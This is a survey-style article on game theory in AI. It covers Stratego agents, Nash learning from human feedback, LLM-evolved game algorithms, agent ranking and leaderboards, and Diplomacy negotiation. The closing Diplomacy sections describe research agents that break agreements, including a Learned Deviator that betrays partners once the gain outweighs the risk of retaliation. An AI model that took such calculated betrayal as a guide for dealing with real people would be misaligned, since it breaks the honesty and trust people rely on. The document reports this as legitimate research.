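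Searches of this kind take a lot of computation when the opponent could be hiding many different things. A hold'em player can have 1,326 different hands, but Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces. In late 2025, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, from four American universities, got round this in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* by training a separate network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, their agent Ataraxos samples likely arrangements, plays out candidate moves in each, and adjusts its policy in favour of the moves that worked best. This took an average of 1.26 seconds per move.

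Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated Stratego player ever. The games were spread over three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to look for weaknesses, and he knew the agent would not adapt to him. This made the match a harder test than DeepNash faced on Gravon. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

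Its training also cost only a few thousand dollars, about 1/500 of what DeepNash's reinforcement learning cost. It needed about 1/30 as many self-play games, so faster hardware and software don't explain the whole saving. Like DeepNash's training method, Ataraxos's penalizes straying from a reference strategy. But Ataraxos's reference for moves stays fixed at nearly random play while the penalty fades and the learning steps shrink. This approach builds on magnetic mirror descent, a method from a 2023 paper that DeepMind's Lanctot co-wrote.

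Simple methods have succeeded elsewhere too. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game in which players can't see most of the map. After seven days of ordinary self-play on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Version 1.6 of OpenSpiel (2025) no longer includes the code for regularised Nash dynamics. DeepNash showed that self-play with a well-chosen penalty could work in a very large game, but DeepMind's specific method is no longer the best one known.

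### Nash learning from human feedback

The same mathematics reached language models in 2023. Developers commonly train a language model on human preferences by showing people pairs of answers and asking which is better. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score r, and train the language model to get high scores. The usual formula for turning scores into preferences is the Bradley–Terry model:

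P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

Single scores can't represent a cycle. If A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. But a group's preferences can form a cycle even when each member is consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three answers and three kinds of people. With suitable numbers, it looks like this:

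| Share of people | Preference | Other pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | B over A | pick at random |
| 35% | A over C | pick at random |
| 35% | C over B | pick at random |

A randomly chosen person prefers B to A 65% of the time, A to C 67.5% of the time, and C to B 67.5% of the time. A reward model gives A the highest score because A has the highest average win rate. A language model trained only to maximise that score would always answer A, even though B wins most comparisons with A. If the first group became slightly larger than the other two, the model would switch entirely to B.

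Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people would prefer the first. Two policies then compete to produce the preferred answer, and training looks for

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π beats π′)

This is a two-player zero-sum game, and training aims to find its Nash equilibrium policy. In the example, this policy gives A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%, and small changes in the groups shift these shares only slightly. The drawback is that people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance.

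Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the current model against a blend of itself and the original model. As in regularised Nash dynamics, the model is penalised for moving away from a reference, and the latest policy converges without averaging over old ones. This saves a lot of memory, because each copy of a language model is very large. Unlike in that method, the reference stays fixed, because the researchers want the model to remain close to its original, known behaviour. Munos had also co-written the 2020 paper that introduced the adjusted rewards.

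In a text summarisation test judged by another language model, the best version of Nash-MD beat a model trained with a reward score in 59.8% of comparisons. Against the same reward-trained model, a version trained by plain self-play won 48.9%, and one trained only against the original model won 14.8%. The comparison with reward-based training is weak evidence, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge, because the preference and reward models may have differed in quality. The differences between the versions are more informative, and they favour training against a blended opponent.

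Nash learning has so far been used mostly in research. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents it as a new theoretical direction that allows for preferences that form cycles. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies it to models that generate images. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged. It samples several answers to a prompt, compares them in pairs and uses a short round of self-play to decide how often to choose each one. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, so large samples take a lot of computation. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes an alternative to the equilibrium and compares how fast the two converge.

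### Algorithms written by language models

Language models have also begun to write the algorithms that solve games. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* used AlphaEvolve to search for new rules for policy-space response oracles and to improve counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard family of methods for poker. These methods keep a running total of regret for each action, which is how much better the player would have done by always choosing it in that situation. The next policy favours actions with positive regret. If three actions have regrets of 6, 2 and −3, the basic rule gives them probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%.

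AlphaEvolve started from an existing version of the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed changes, and the system kept those that lowered exploitability on four small games. The researchers compared the resulting algorithm with established methods on 18 games, including those four, and it had the lowest exploitability on 15.

It was also complicated, so they removed parts to see which mattered. Three ideas did most of the work:

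- **A late start.** The algorithm ignores its first 500 rounds when it computes the average strategy, because early play is poor.
- **Fast forgetting of negative regret.** At round 100, it keeps 99.9% of an action's positive regret but only 39% of its negative regret, so an action that once did badly can soon return.
- **Anticipation.** It gives extra weight to the latest regrets, as a forecast of the next ones.

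A version with only these three parts typically had about 24% lower exploitability than the full program on new games, but about six times higher exploitability on the four training games. AlphaEvolve had evidently fitted some of its additions too closely to the training games, and people had to find and remove them. The late start may also suit the test conditions, since 500 rounds was half of each run. The results come from a single run of AlphaEvolve, and the new algorithms have no proof of convergence.

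A second project, described in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), used Gemini 3.5 Flash to evolve a search method that works in any game, alongside advice specific to each of 50 training games. To tell whether a good result came from the search or the advice, the researchers tested each new search method against a standard one given the same advice. An automatic check rejected programs that looked at an opponent's hidden cards.

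The evolved methods ranked above the standard kind of search used in AlphaZero on 62% of 19 new games from OpenSpiel and 70% of 360 software-generated games. When both used trained neural networks to guide the search, they performed about equally. Against specialist programs on their easiest settings, the new methods scored at most 7% in chess and 10% in small-board Go, so better search did not make up for a lack of knowledge about the game.

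The program was still weak at games with hidden information. In Leduc poker, its exploitability rose from 0.91 to 1.21 when it also used its evolved method for guessing the opponent's cards. Li and colleagues explain that if a program draws conclusions from an opponent's moves, the opponent can deceive it.

### Too many equilibria

Nearly all the strongest results in this area come from two-player zero-sum games. If such a game has several equilibria, they all give the same payoffs, and a player's strategy from one equilibrium is safe against an opponent's strategy from another. Neither property is guaranteed in games with more players or mixed motives.

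Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and crash otherwise. Both safe outcomes are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each driver chooses a side at random, and they crash half the time. All three have an exploitability of zero, so the measure that works so well in poker doesn't distinguish the good equilibria from the bad one. One pair of agents may also learn to keep left while another learns to keep right, and a driver from the first pair will then crash if it meets one from the second.

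*Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (2025) defines the equilibrium selection problem as one in which agents have to agree on one of several equilibria, perhaps without being able to communicate. This problem can also disrupt learning. In Nash-Q learning, a 2003 extension of Q-learning, each agent repeatedly computes an equilibrium from its current estimates and uses that equilibrium to update the estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the agents' estimates can diverge if they pick different equilibria, and that the known guarantees require very favourable payoffs at every step.

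Finding even one equilibrium can take too long. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) notes that the problem is PPAD-hard for general games with many players, even when each player moves only once. No known fast method solves every problem in this class. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute, which is another reason to use them. But a game usually has many of these too, and some are bad for every player.

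An equilibrium also offers less protection in these games. With three players, an equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing if both opponents change their play at the same time.

Researchers therefore need a further criterion for choosing among equilibria. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) steers learning agents towards correlated equilibria that are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. This criterion rules out needless crashes on the narrow road, but it doesn't resolve conflicts of interest. In Chicken, one equilibrium favours the first driver and another favours the second, and both are efficient.

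## Ranking agents and models with game theory and voting rules

Researchers who build many agents or compare many language models need a way to rank them. Results between agents can be recorded in a payoff table with one row and one column per agent, as in policy-space response oracles. The most common way to rank agents from such a table is the Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. Since 2018, DeepMind researchers have worked on alternatives drawn from game theory and social choice theory, the study of how to combine many votes into one decision.

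### How Elo works and where it misleads

Elo gives each player i a rating rᵢ and predicts that i beats j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

A player 200 points ahead should win about 76% of games. After each game, the system moves the ratings towards the result:

rᵢ ← rᵢ + K [ S − P(i beats j) ]

S is 1 if i won and 0 if i lost, and K is usually 16 or 32. With K = 32, beating an equal opponent earns 16 points, and beating someone 200 points higher earns about 24.

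A rating system such as Elo, which gives each player a single number, can't represent cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors. All three throws get the same rating, so Elo predicts even odds for every match, although rock always beats scissors. This limitation also led to Nash learning from human feedback.

Cycles also occur among Go programs. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to results from seven versions of AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of their games, the second version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of their games. The favourite predicted from Elo ratings was wrong in two of these three pairings. With two extra numbers per program to capture cycles, the predicted favourite was right in all three.

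Elo ratings also depend on who else is in the pool, even when there is no cycle among the agents. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023), A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If the pool contains ten copies of B, Elo gives A only a 63% chance of beating C, because the many close games against B outweigh the one-sided games between A and C.

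### Nash averaging

A rating method is clone-invariant if adding a copy of an agent leaves everyone's rating unchanged. Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in the same paper, has this property.

Suppose three agents, Rock, Paper and Scissors, almost always throw the move they are named after, so the favourite in each pairing wins 99% of games. Each agent wins half its games on average. Adding a copy of Rock, which wins half its games against the original, gives Paper two opponents it usually beats instead of one, and Scissors two it usually loses to.

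| Agent | Average win rate against the others | Nash weight | Nash average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 50% | 1/6 | 0 |
| Copy of Rock | 50% | 1/6 | 0 |
| Paper | 66% | 1/3 | 0 |
| Scissors | 34% | 1/3 | 0 |

The average win rate now favours Paper, although nothing about Paper has changed. Nash averaging instead goes through three steps:

1. Convert each win probability p into log-odds, A = log(p / (1 − p)). An even match scores 0, and a 99% favourite scores about 4.6.
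2. Treat the table as a zero-sum game in which two players each pick an agent, and find the equilibrium mixture. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
3. Score each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture.

The equilibrium gives a third of the weight to rock, split equally between its two copies. Paper therefore scores (1/6 + 1/6) × 4.6 − 1/3 × 4.6 = 0, and the other agents also score 0. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight and ranks first.

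The method also works on a table of agents and tasks, where one player picks agents and the other picks the tasks they do worst on. In both cases, the most even equilibrium always exists and is unique. Linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly. Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, and humans tied for first with the best programs. The researchers concluded that programs had looked better than people partly because the collection contained too many games that suited programs.

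That conclusion relies on very few games, because an opponent who picks the hardest tasks ignores the rest. In a similar test with eight agents, Lanctot and colleagues found that Nash averaging used only four of the 54 Atari games. When they added a random player and a human, it again used four games, but only one was from the original four. Balduzzi and colleagues had themselves warned that users of the method lose control over the choice of tasks. Small errors in the data can matter too. In one of their three-agent examples, a tiny change in the results shifts the mixture from an even split between two agents to all the weight on one.

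### α-Rank and evolving populations

Nash averaging covers only two-player zero-sum games. In other games, equilibria are harder to find and choose between, so *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) instead examines which agents would survive in an evolving population.

The method takes a table of average payoffs for every combination of agents. It models one population for each role in the game, and all members of a population start with the same agent. Occasionally a member switches to a different agent, which then spreads through the population or dies out. The odds depend on how well the new agent does against the agents in the other roles, or against the existing members if the game has only one population. The number α sets how strongly success affects these odds. An agent's score is the share of time its population spends using it in the long run.

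In rock-paper-scissors, the population keeps moving from rock to paper to scissors and back, spending a third of its time on each. Unlike Elo, α-Rank represents this cycle. It always gives a single ranking, and its computing time grows only polynomially with the number of combinations of agents. But that number can be huge. A seven-player game with ten agents to choose from for each player has ten million combinations.

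α-Rank isn't clone-invariant. With a second Rock and a high α, a population using Scissors faces two possible newcomers that beat it, so it changes twice as fast as before. Paper's share rises to 40%, and Scissors and the two Rocks get 20% each.

### Tasks as voters

General-purpose agents are harder to rank because their scores on different tasks may have no common scale. For example, points in one video game can't be converted into seconds saved in another. Voting-as-Evaluation, a 2023 method from Lanctot and colleagues, doesn't need a common scale. It treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, then combines the rankings with a voting rule.

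Suppose that five tasks rank three agents like this:

| Tasks | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 2 | C, A, B |
| 1 | B, C, A |

C beats A on three tasks to two, and B by the same margin. C is therefore a Condorcet winner, meaning an agent that beats every other agent head-to-head. But A beats B on four tasks to one, so A and C each win six of their ten single-task comparisons, and Elo rates them equally.

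An evaluator can choose a voting rule by its guarantees. In the table below, "merging" means that an agent that ranks first on each of two sets of tasks also ranks first when the sets are combined. The table gives the computation required in terms of m, the number of agents.

| Rule | Ranks a Condorcet winner first | Clone-invariant | Merging | Cost grows with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borda (points for each place) | no | no | yes | m |
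| Copeland (count head-to-head wins) | yes | no | no | m² |
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | no | m³ |
| Schulze | yes | yes | no | m³ |
| Kemeny–Young (fewest disagreements) | yes | no | no | m! |
| Maximal lotteries | yes | yes | yes | a power of m |

No rule that always names a definite winner can both choose the Condorcet winner whenever one exists and satisfy the merging condition. Maximal lotteries avoid this conflict by assigning each agent a probability. These probabilities are the equilibrium of a zero-sum game whose payoffs are the margins between agents. In the example, C gets a probability of 100%. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and repeat the calculation on the remaining agents.

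They tried this on AgentBench, which tests language models on eight practical tasks such as shopping online and using a database. Among 25 models, GPT-4 came first under every voting rule. Lower in the rankings, two models had nearly the same overall score, but one of them, text-davinci-002, beat every model below it head to head. Nash averaging put 87% of its weight on web shopping, the one task where GPT-4 wasn't first, and ranked GPT-4 equal with the weaker GPT-3.5.

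Rankings based on votes can predict results well, even though a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Lanctot and colleagues ranked 52,958 people who had played the seven-player negotiation game Diplomacy, then predicted the finishing order in games they had held back. Copeland's rule made fewer errors than Elo, while Borda's made more.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Voting rules usually assume that every voter ranks every candidate, but no Diplomacy player has played against all the others. The Kemeny–Young rule also takes a lot of computation when there are many agents. It chooses the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the votes. For the five tasks above, that ranking is C, A, B, which disagrees with the votes on five of 15 pairwise comparisons. With 16 agents, there are about 21 trillion possible rankings.

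Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, turned this search into a problem that ordinary machine learning methods can handle. Each agent gets a rating θ, and whenever a vote places a above b, the method adds a penalty of

1 / (1 + exp((θₐ − θ_b)/τ))

The penalty is close to 0 if the ratings clearly agree with the vote and close to 1 if they clearly disagree. τ sets how sharply the penalty changes between the two. With τ = 1 and ratings of 30 for C, 20 for A and 10 for B, the penalties from the five tasks add up to almost exactly 5, the number of disagreements. Elo's penalty for a wrong prediction has no upper limit, so a few surprising results can change its ratings a lot.

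The method accepts partial rankings and can update its ratings after each new result. If there is a Condorcet winner, the best possible ratings always put it first. Lanctot and colleagues tested the method on 865 sets of real votes. Its rankings differed from the ideal ones on an average of 0% to 4.3% of pairs, depending on the test. In simulated tournaments, the method recovered the true order better than the alternatives when at least 59% of the results were missing. It also gave the best predictions on the Diplomacy data.

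### Deviation ratings and language-model leaderboards

On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, users submit prompts and vote for the better of two answers, and the site calculates Elo ratings from the votes. Similar prompts can pile up, either because someone submits them on purpose or because many people ask about the same topic, and each one moves the ratings. The voting methods don't solve this problem, because they protect against copies of agents but still count every copy of a task.

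DeepMind's researchers disagree about whether a ranking method should ignore repeated tasks. In 2023, Lanctot and colleagues argued that ignoring them gives evaluators no way to mark some tasks as more important. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, argued that an open leaderboard needs protection against both repeated tasks and repeated models. Lanctot is an author of both papers. The answer seems to depend on who picks the tasks. A repeated task can be a deliberate choice in a fixed test, but it may be spam on a website where anyone can submit tasks.

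Liu and colleagues treat a leaderboard as a game with three players. Two players each pick a model and try to win the comparison. The third picks a prompt and earns more the further apart the two models' answers are in quality. Models are rated by how well they do at an equilibrium of this game, where a prompt matters only if it separates strong models.

They tested this on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. At first, the equilibrium rankings were close to Elo's. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 extra prompts, it fell far down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even with 500. Its first place is poor evidence of quality because it judged its own answers, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the methods.

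Liu and colleagues also simulated developers releasing a series of models, each designed to top the leaderboard. The models specialised in whatever skill was most common in the prompts when ranked by Elo, but improved across a wider range of skills when ranked by equilibrium ratings.

Different equilibria of this game may produce different rankings. The usual remedy is to pick the equilibrium that spreads weight most evenly across strategies, but this lets copies affect the ranking again. If one strategy appears nine times and another appears once, an even spread puts 90% of the weight on the first. Liu and colleagues therefore developed a measure of evenness that counts identical strategies as one.

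Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, found a way to avoid choosing an equilibrium at all. They use coarse correlated equilibria, a variant of correlated equilibria in which players must decide whether to follow the device before it tells them their action. A strategy's rating is the average amount its player would gain by ignoring the device and always using that strategy:

r(a′) = Σₐ σ(a) [ G(a′, a₋ₚ) − G(a) ]

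Here σ is the device's distribution over joint actions a, G is the player's payoff, and a₋ₚ stands for the other players' actions. At an equilibrium, no rating can be above zero. The method finds a distribution that makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes the ratings that reach this limit, and repeats for the rest. Several equilibria may remain, but they all give the same ratings.

Deviation ratings exist for every finite game, with any number of players, and Marris and colleagues proved that they are unique and clone-invariant. A strategy that always does at least as well as another never gets a lower rating. In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings match Nash averages up to a constant. Computing them takes at most one linear program per strategy, but each program must cover every combination of strategies. For 17 models and 500 prompts, that is 17 × 17 × 500 = 144,500 combinations.

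On LiveBench, a set of 18 language-model tasks, Elo and simple averages gave nearly the same ratings. Deviation ratings put OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in joint first place. Each was strong on a different task, for example Claude on writing code and Gemini on summarising. Marris and colleagues argue that nobody can rank such models against each other without deciding which tasks matter more.

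### Kaggle Game Arena

Games are another way to evaluate language models. The tests get harder as the opponents improve, and nobody has to judge the answers. Google announced Game Arena, run by its data science platform Kaggle, on August 4, 2025, according to the references in *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a paper on how language models play games with hidden information.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reported results in September 2026 for models that had been available in February. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess and 20,000 hands of two-player poker. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair played every series of deals twice, with the cards swapped. In each of 31,472 games of Werewolf, eight players argued in text about which two of them were secretly werewolves. Eight models played all three games.

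| Model | Chess (Elo, weakest model = 0) | Poker (big blinds won per 100 hands) | Werewolf rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | 5 |

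Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, where it folded too often. GPT-5.2 was the only model to beat every poker opponent. Grok 4's average put it third in the full field of ten, but this was misleading because it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings and owed its position to large wins against weak players. The organisers don't yet combine the games into one rating.

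Werewolf needs a more complex rating because the roles are unequal. Under the usual rules, the villagers won 73% of games when Gemini 3 Pro played every part. The Seer, who can check one player's role each night, announced itself and had the Doctor protect it every night. The organisers changed the rules to prevent this, which lowered the villagers' win rate to 57%. They then used an equilibrium method based on Liu and colleagues' work, in which one player chooses a role and two others choose models for it.

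The results partly address the concern that equilibrium ratings are too sensitive to noise. Before solving the game, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues replaced each difference in win rates with the probability that one model is really better than the other in that role, so noisy roles counted for less. They also chose a correlated equilibrium that spreads its weight widely, because a Nash equilibrium might have relied on a single role.

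The equilibrium method, Elo, Copeland's rule and ranked pairs all put the eight Werewolf models in the same order, so a simple method would have been enough to rank them. The equilibrium ratings did separate the top models more clearly than Elo. The full results contained no cycles. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two on average, but these came from having too few games, so modelling them would have meant fitting noise.

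### Simpler scores in practice

Elo remains common partly because it is easy to explain. A gap in Elo ratings can be converted into a chance of winning, but a deviation rating has no such simple interpretation. Marris and colleagues partly address this by splitting each model's rating into contributions from individual tasks, which is how they identified the four leaders' different strengths.

Researchers have made some use of the newer methods. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) builds on α-Rank. Li and colleagues compared their game-playing programs by ranking them within each game with α-Rank, then treating each game as a voter and combining the rankings with Soft Condorcet Optimization. The Habermas Machine, a DeepMind system that helps groups of people find agreement, also uses voting rules.

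Other evaluators use simpler scores. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gave language models an hour each to write a program that plays StarCraft, then fitted Elo ratings to the games. An October update, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), instead used each model's average win rate against a fixed list of opponents written by people. GPT-6 Astra came first but won only 7% of its games against the three strongest opponents. Adding copies of one model can't change another model's score when the list is fixed, so the benchmark gets some of the protection of clone invariance without computing an equilibrium. The ranking still depends on which opponents are on the list.

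## Diplomacy, negotiation and binding agreements

Players of the board game Diplomacy, like those of Werewolf, spend much of the game talking, but mostly to make deals. Seven players each control the armies and fleets of a European power before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres. Holding more of them lets a player build more units, and the first player to hold a majority wins. Before each turn, players negotiate in private, but the rules don't oblige them to keep their promises. They then write down their orders in secret and reveal them all at once.

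All units are equally strong, so players need help to advance. Suppose France orders an army from Paris into Burgundy, and Germany orders one there from Munich. Neither gets in. If a second French army, in Marseilles, supports the move, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, the second French army can no longer give support, and the other French army and the German army block each other again. Germany needs Italy's help, but has to commit its own orders before it knows whether Italy has kept its word.

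In Diplomacy, an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee a good result against six opponents who can ally against it, and self-play can teach agents conventions that outsiders don't share. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Meta, reports that a self-play method that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game did poorly in games with several people because it had not learned what human allies expect.

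### Learning to play without messages

In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained DeepMind agents to play a version of Diplomacy in which players can't send messages. The players' orders can combine in between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ ways each turn, too many for any program to check. The agents started by imitating human games, as an earlier program, DipNet, had done. DipNet's developers had then tried reinforcement learning, but it brought little improvement.

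Anthony and colleagues made progress with a shortcut called sampled best responses:

1. Use a trained policy to sample several sets of orders that the other six players might give.
2. Sample some candidate orders for the agent itself.
3. Combine each candidate with each sampled set, work out the next position, and estimate the agent's chance of winning from there with a second network.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest average.

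In symbols, the value of candidate c in state s is

Q(c) = (1/B) Σₖ v(T(s, (c, bₖ)))

where b₁ to b_B are the sampled orders of the other players, T gives the next position and v estimates its value. Suppose a bold attack leads to a 30% chance of winning against two of four samples and no chance against the other two. It averages 15%, so a cautious order worth 16% every time is slightly better.

The agents played many games with this method, and the researchers trained new networks to predict the chosen orders and the results, then repeated the process with those networks. In the strongest version, the sampled opponents came from randomly chosen earlier networks, as in fictitious play. Fictitious play has a weaker guarantee with more than two players than in two-player zero-sum games. Anthony and colleagues proved that an idealised form converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

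An agent no better than its six opponents should average about 14%, or one seventh. The strongest version averaged 19.4% against six copies of DipNet, while a single DipNet averaged only 0.8% against six copies of the new agent. Later networks nearly always beat earlier ones, so training wasn't merely cycling through strategies. But the agents were still easy to exploit, and the best opponent the researchers built for this purpose won 48% of its games against six copies of the same agent.

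### Alliances and contracts

These agents could support each other's units but had no way to agree to do so. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied why alliances are hard to learn. If three players compete for a fixed prize, two can work together to gain at the third's expense, but each may gain even more by betraying its ally.

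They built a game called Gifting to show this. Each of three players starts with five chips, and on each turn gives one to another player or throws it away. The player who has received the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie share it. In a simplified version, players A and B have one chip each and choose at the same time, knowing that the third player, C, will throw its only chip away. A's and B's shares of the prize are then as follows.

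| | B gives to A | B discards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A gives to B** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| **A discards** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Discarding is better for A whatever B does, as testifying is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A and B would gain as much by taking turns betraying each other as by both giving, so the game does not meet one of the conditions for a social dilemma that Leibo and colleagues set in 2017. Hughes and colleagues count it as a dilemma anyway, because learning agents fail in such games too. Of 1,000 three-player games they generated at random, 54% contained a dilemma of this kind for at least one fixed behaviour of the third player.

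In the full game, independent learners soon threw away all their chips and ended in a three-way tie. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied another player's actions, that player learned to give chips. So the learners could take advantage of a reliable partner, but failed to become reliable when they played only with each other.

Hughes and colleagues then let agents sign contracts. On each turn, an agent could name a partner, an action it would take and an action it wanted in return. If two agents made matching offers, the software forced both to comply. Two agents that could sign contracts learned to exchange chips and shut out a third that could not. When all three could sign, they competed for partners.

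Forcing agents to fulfil their contracts is a drastic form of enforcement, so the researchers also tried fines. An agent lost a point if it didn't fulfil a signed contract within six time steps. At first, agents learned not to sign contracts, because they acted at random early in training and often broke them. The researchers had to push agents to offer contracts during training until they learned to fulfil them. The agents then formed alliances, but they gave fewer chips than under forced contracts, probably because some agreements still failed.

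### Two ways to make a deal

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) added contracts to Diplomacy in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*. Each contract covered two players and only the coming turn. They used the networks that Anthony and colleagues had trained, without training them further, and tested two protocols, or sets of negotiating rules.

Under the **Mutual Proposal** protocol, the only contract available is peace, which bars each side from attacking the other's units or supply centres, or helping anyone else to do so. An agent simulates the next turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if that improves its chance of winning. The contract takes effect if both sides propose it, and an agent can be at peace with several others at once.

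Under **Propose-Choose**, a contract between two players specifies every order they will give. Each agent first offers one contract to each of the other players. It then picks one contract from those it has offered or received. Two agents have a deal only if they pick the same contract, so if an offer mostly benefits its proposer, the recipient will probably choose a rival's offer instead.

To compare possible contracts, agents use the Nash bargaining solution, another of John Nash's ideas. If two players have values d₁⁰ and d₂⁰ without a deal, and a deal would give them d₁ and d₂, its score is

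(d₁ − d₁⁰)(d₂ − d₂⁰)

The agents consider only deals that leave both sides better off, and prefer the one with the highest score. For example, if France would have a 10% chance of winning without a deal and Germany 20%, the agents consider only deals that raise both chances.

| Deal | France | Germany | Score, in squared percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 16% | 22% | 6 × 2 = 12 |
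| Y | 14% | 24% | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Z | 20% | 19% | ruled out, since Germany loses |

They would choose Y, which splits the gain evenly. But France might have an offer from Italy that would raise its chance to 13%. That offer becomes France's alternative, so X now scores 3 × 2 = 6 and Y scores 1 × 4 = 4. They would then choose X, which is better for France. Kramár and colleagues' agents estimate these alternatives by simulating the deals that every pair of players might make, then updating the estimates several times.

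At first, the software made all contracts binding. In 10,000 games for each mix of players, agents that negotiated won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that couldn't communicate. With peace contracts, the largest advantage was 56%. Part of the difference is probably that peace contracts only prevent attacks, whereas contracts over exact orders can arrange a joint attack.

### Breaking agreements and punishing it

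The real game does not enforce agreements, so Kramár and colleagues next allowed agents to break them. A Simple Deviator makes deals and then chooses its orders as if it had made none. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will comply, then breaks the deal if its best orders for doing so look better than its best orders for keeping it. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

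The researchers gave the honest agents two possible defences. A Binary Negotiator makes no more deals with an agent that has broken one with it, for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent also tries to hurt the offender. Instead of maximising its own chance of winning, Vᵢ, it maximises

Vᵢ − αVⱼ

where Vⱼ is the offender's chance. In the experiments, α was 1. If one set of orders gives the agent 20% and the offender 15%, the difference is 5 points. If another gives them 18% and 5%, the difference is 13, so the agent accepts a lower chance of winning in order to punish.

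Refusing further deals greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Active punishment by Sanctioning Agents worked better, and when these agents were in the majority, they won more often than the deviators. They were also at no disadvantage in games where everyone kept their agreements, because they behaved exactly like ordinary negotiators.

A Conditional Deviator is a poor test of this defence because it breaks agreements for even a small gain and soon turns other players against it. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps every agreement until the immediate gain from a breach is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate much. They chose the thresholds for both conditions by trying many combinations against six Sanctioning Agents.

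| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Games won after breaking an agreement | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The threat of punishment made keeping agreements the best choice for most of the game, because an agent that broke one early could be punished over many remaining turns. Near the end, or when the victim was weak, the threat was too small to outweigh the gain from betrayal. People play Diplomacy in a similar way, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal.

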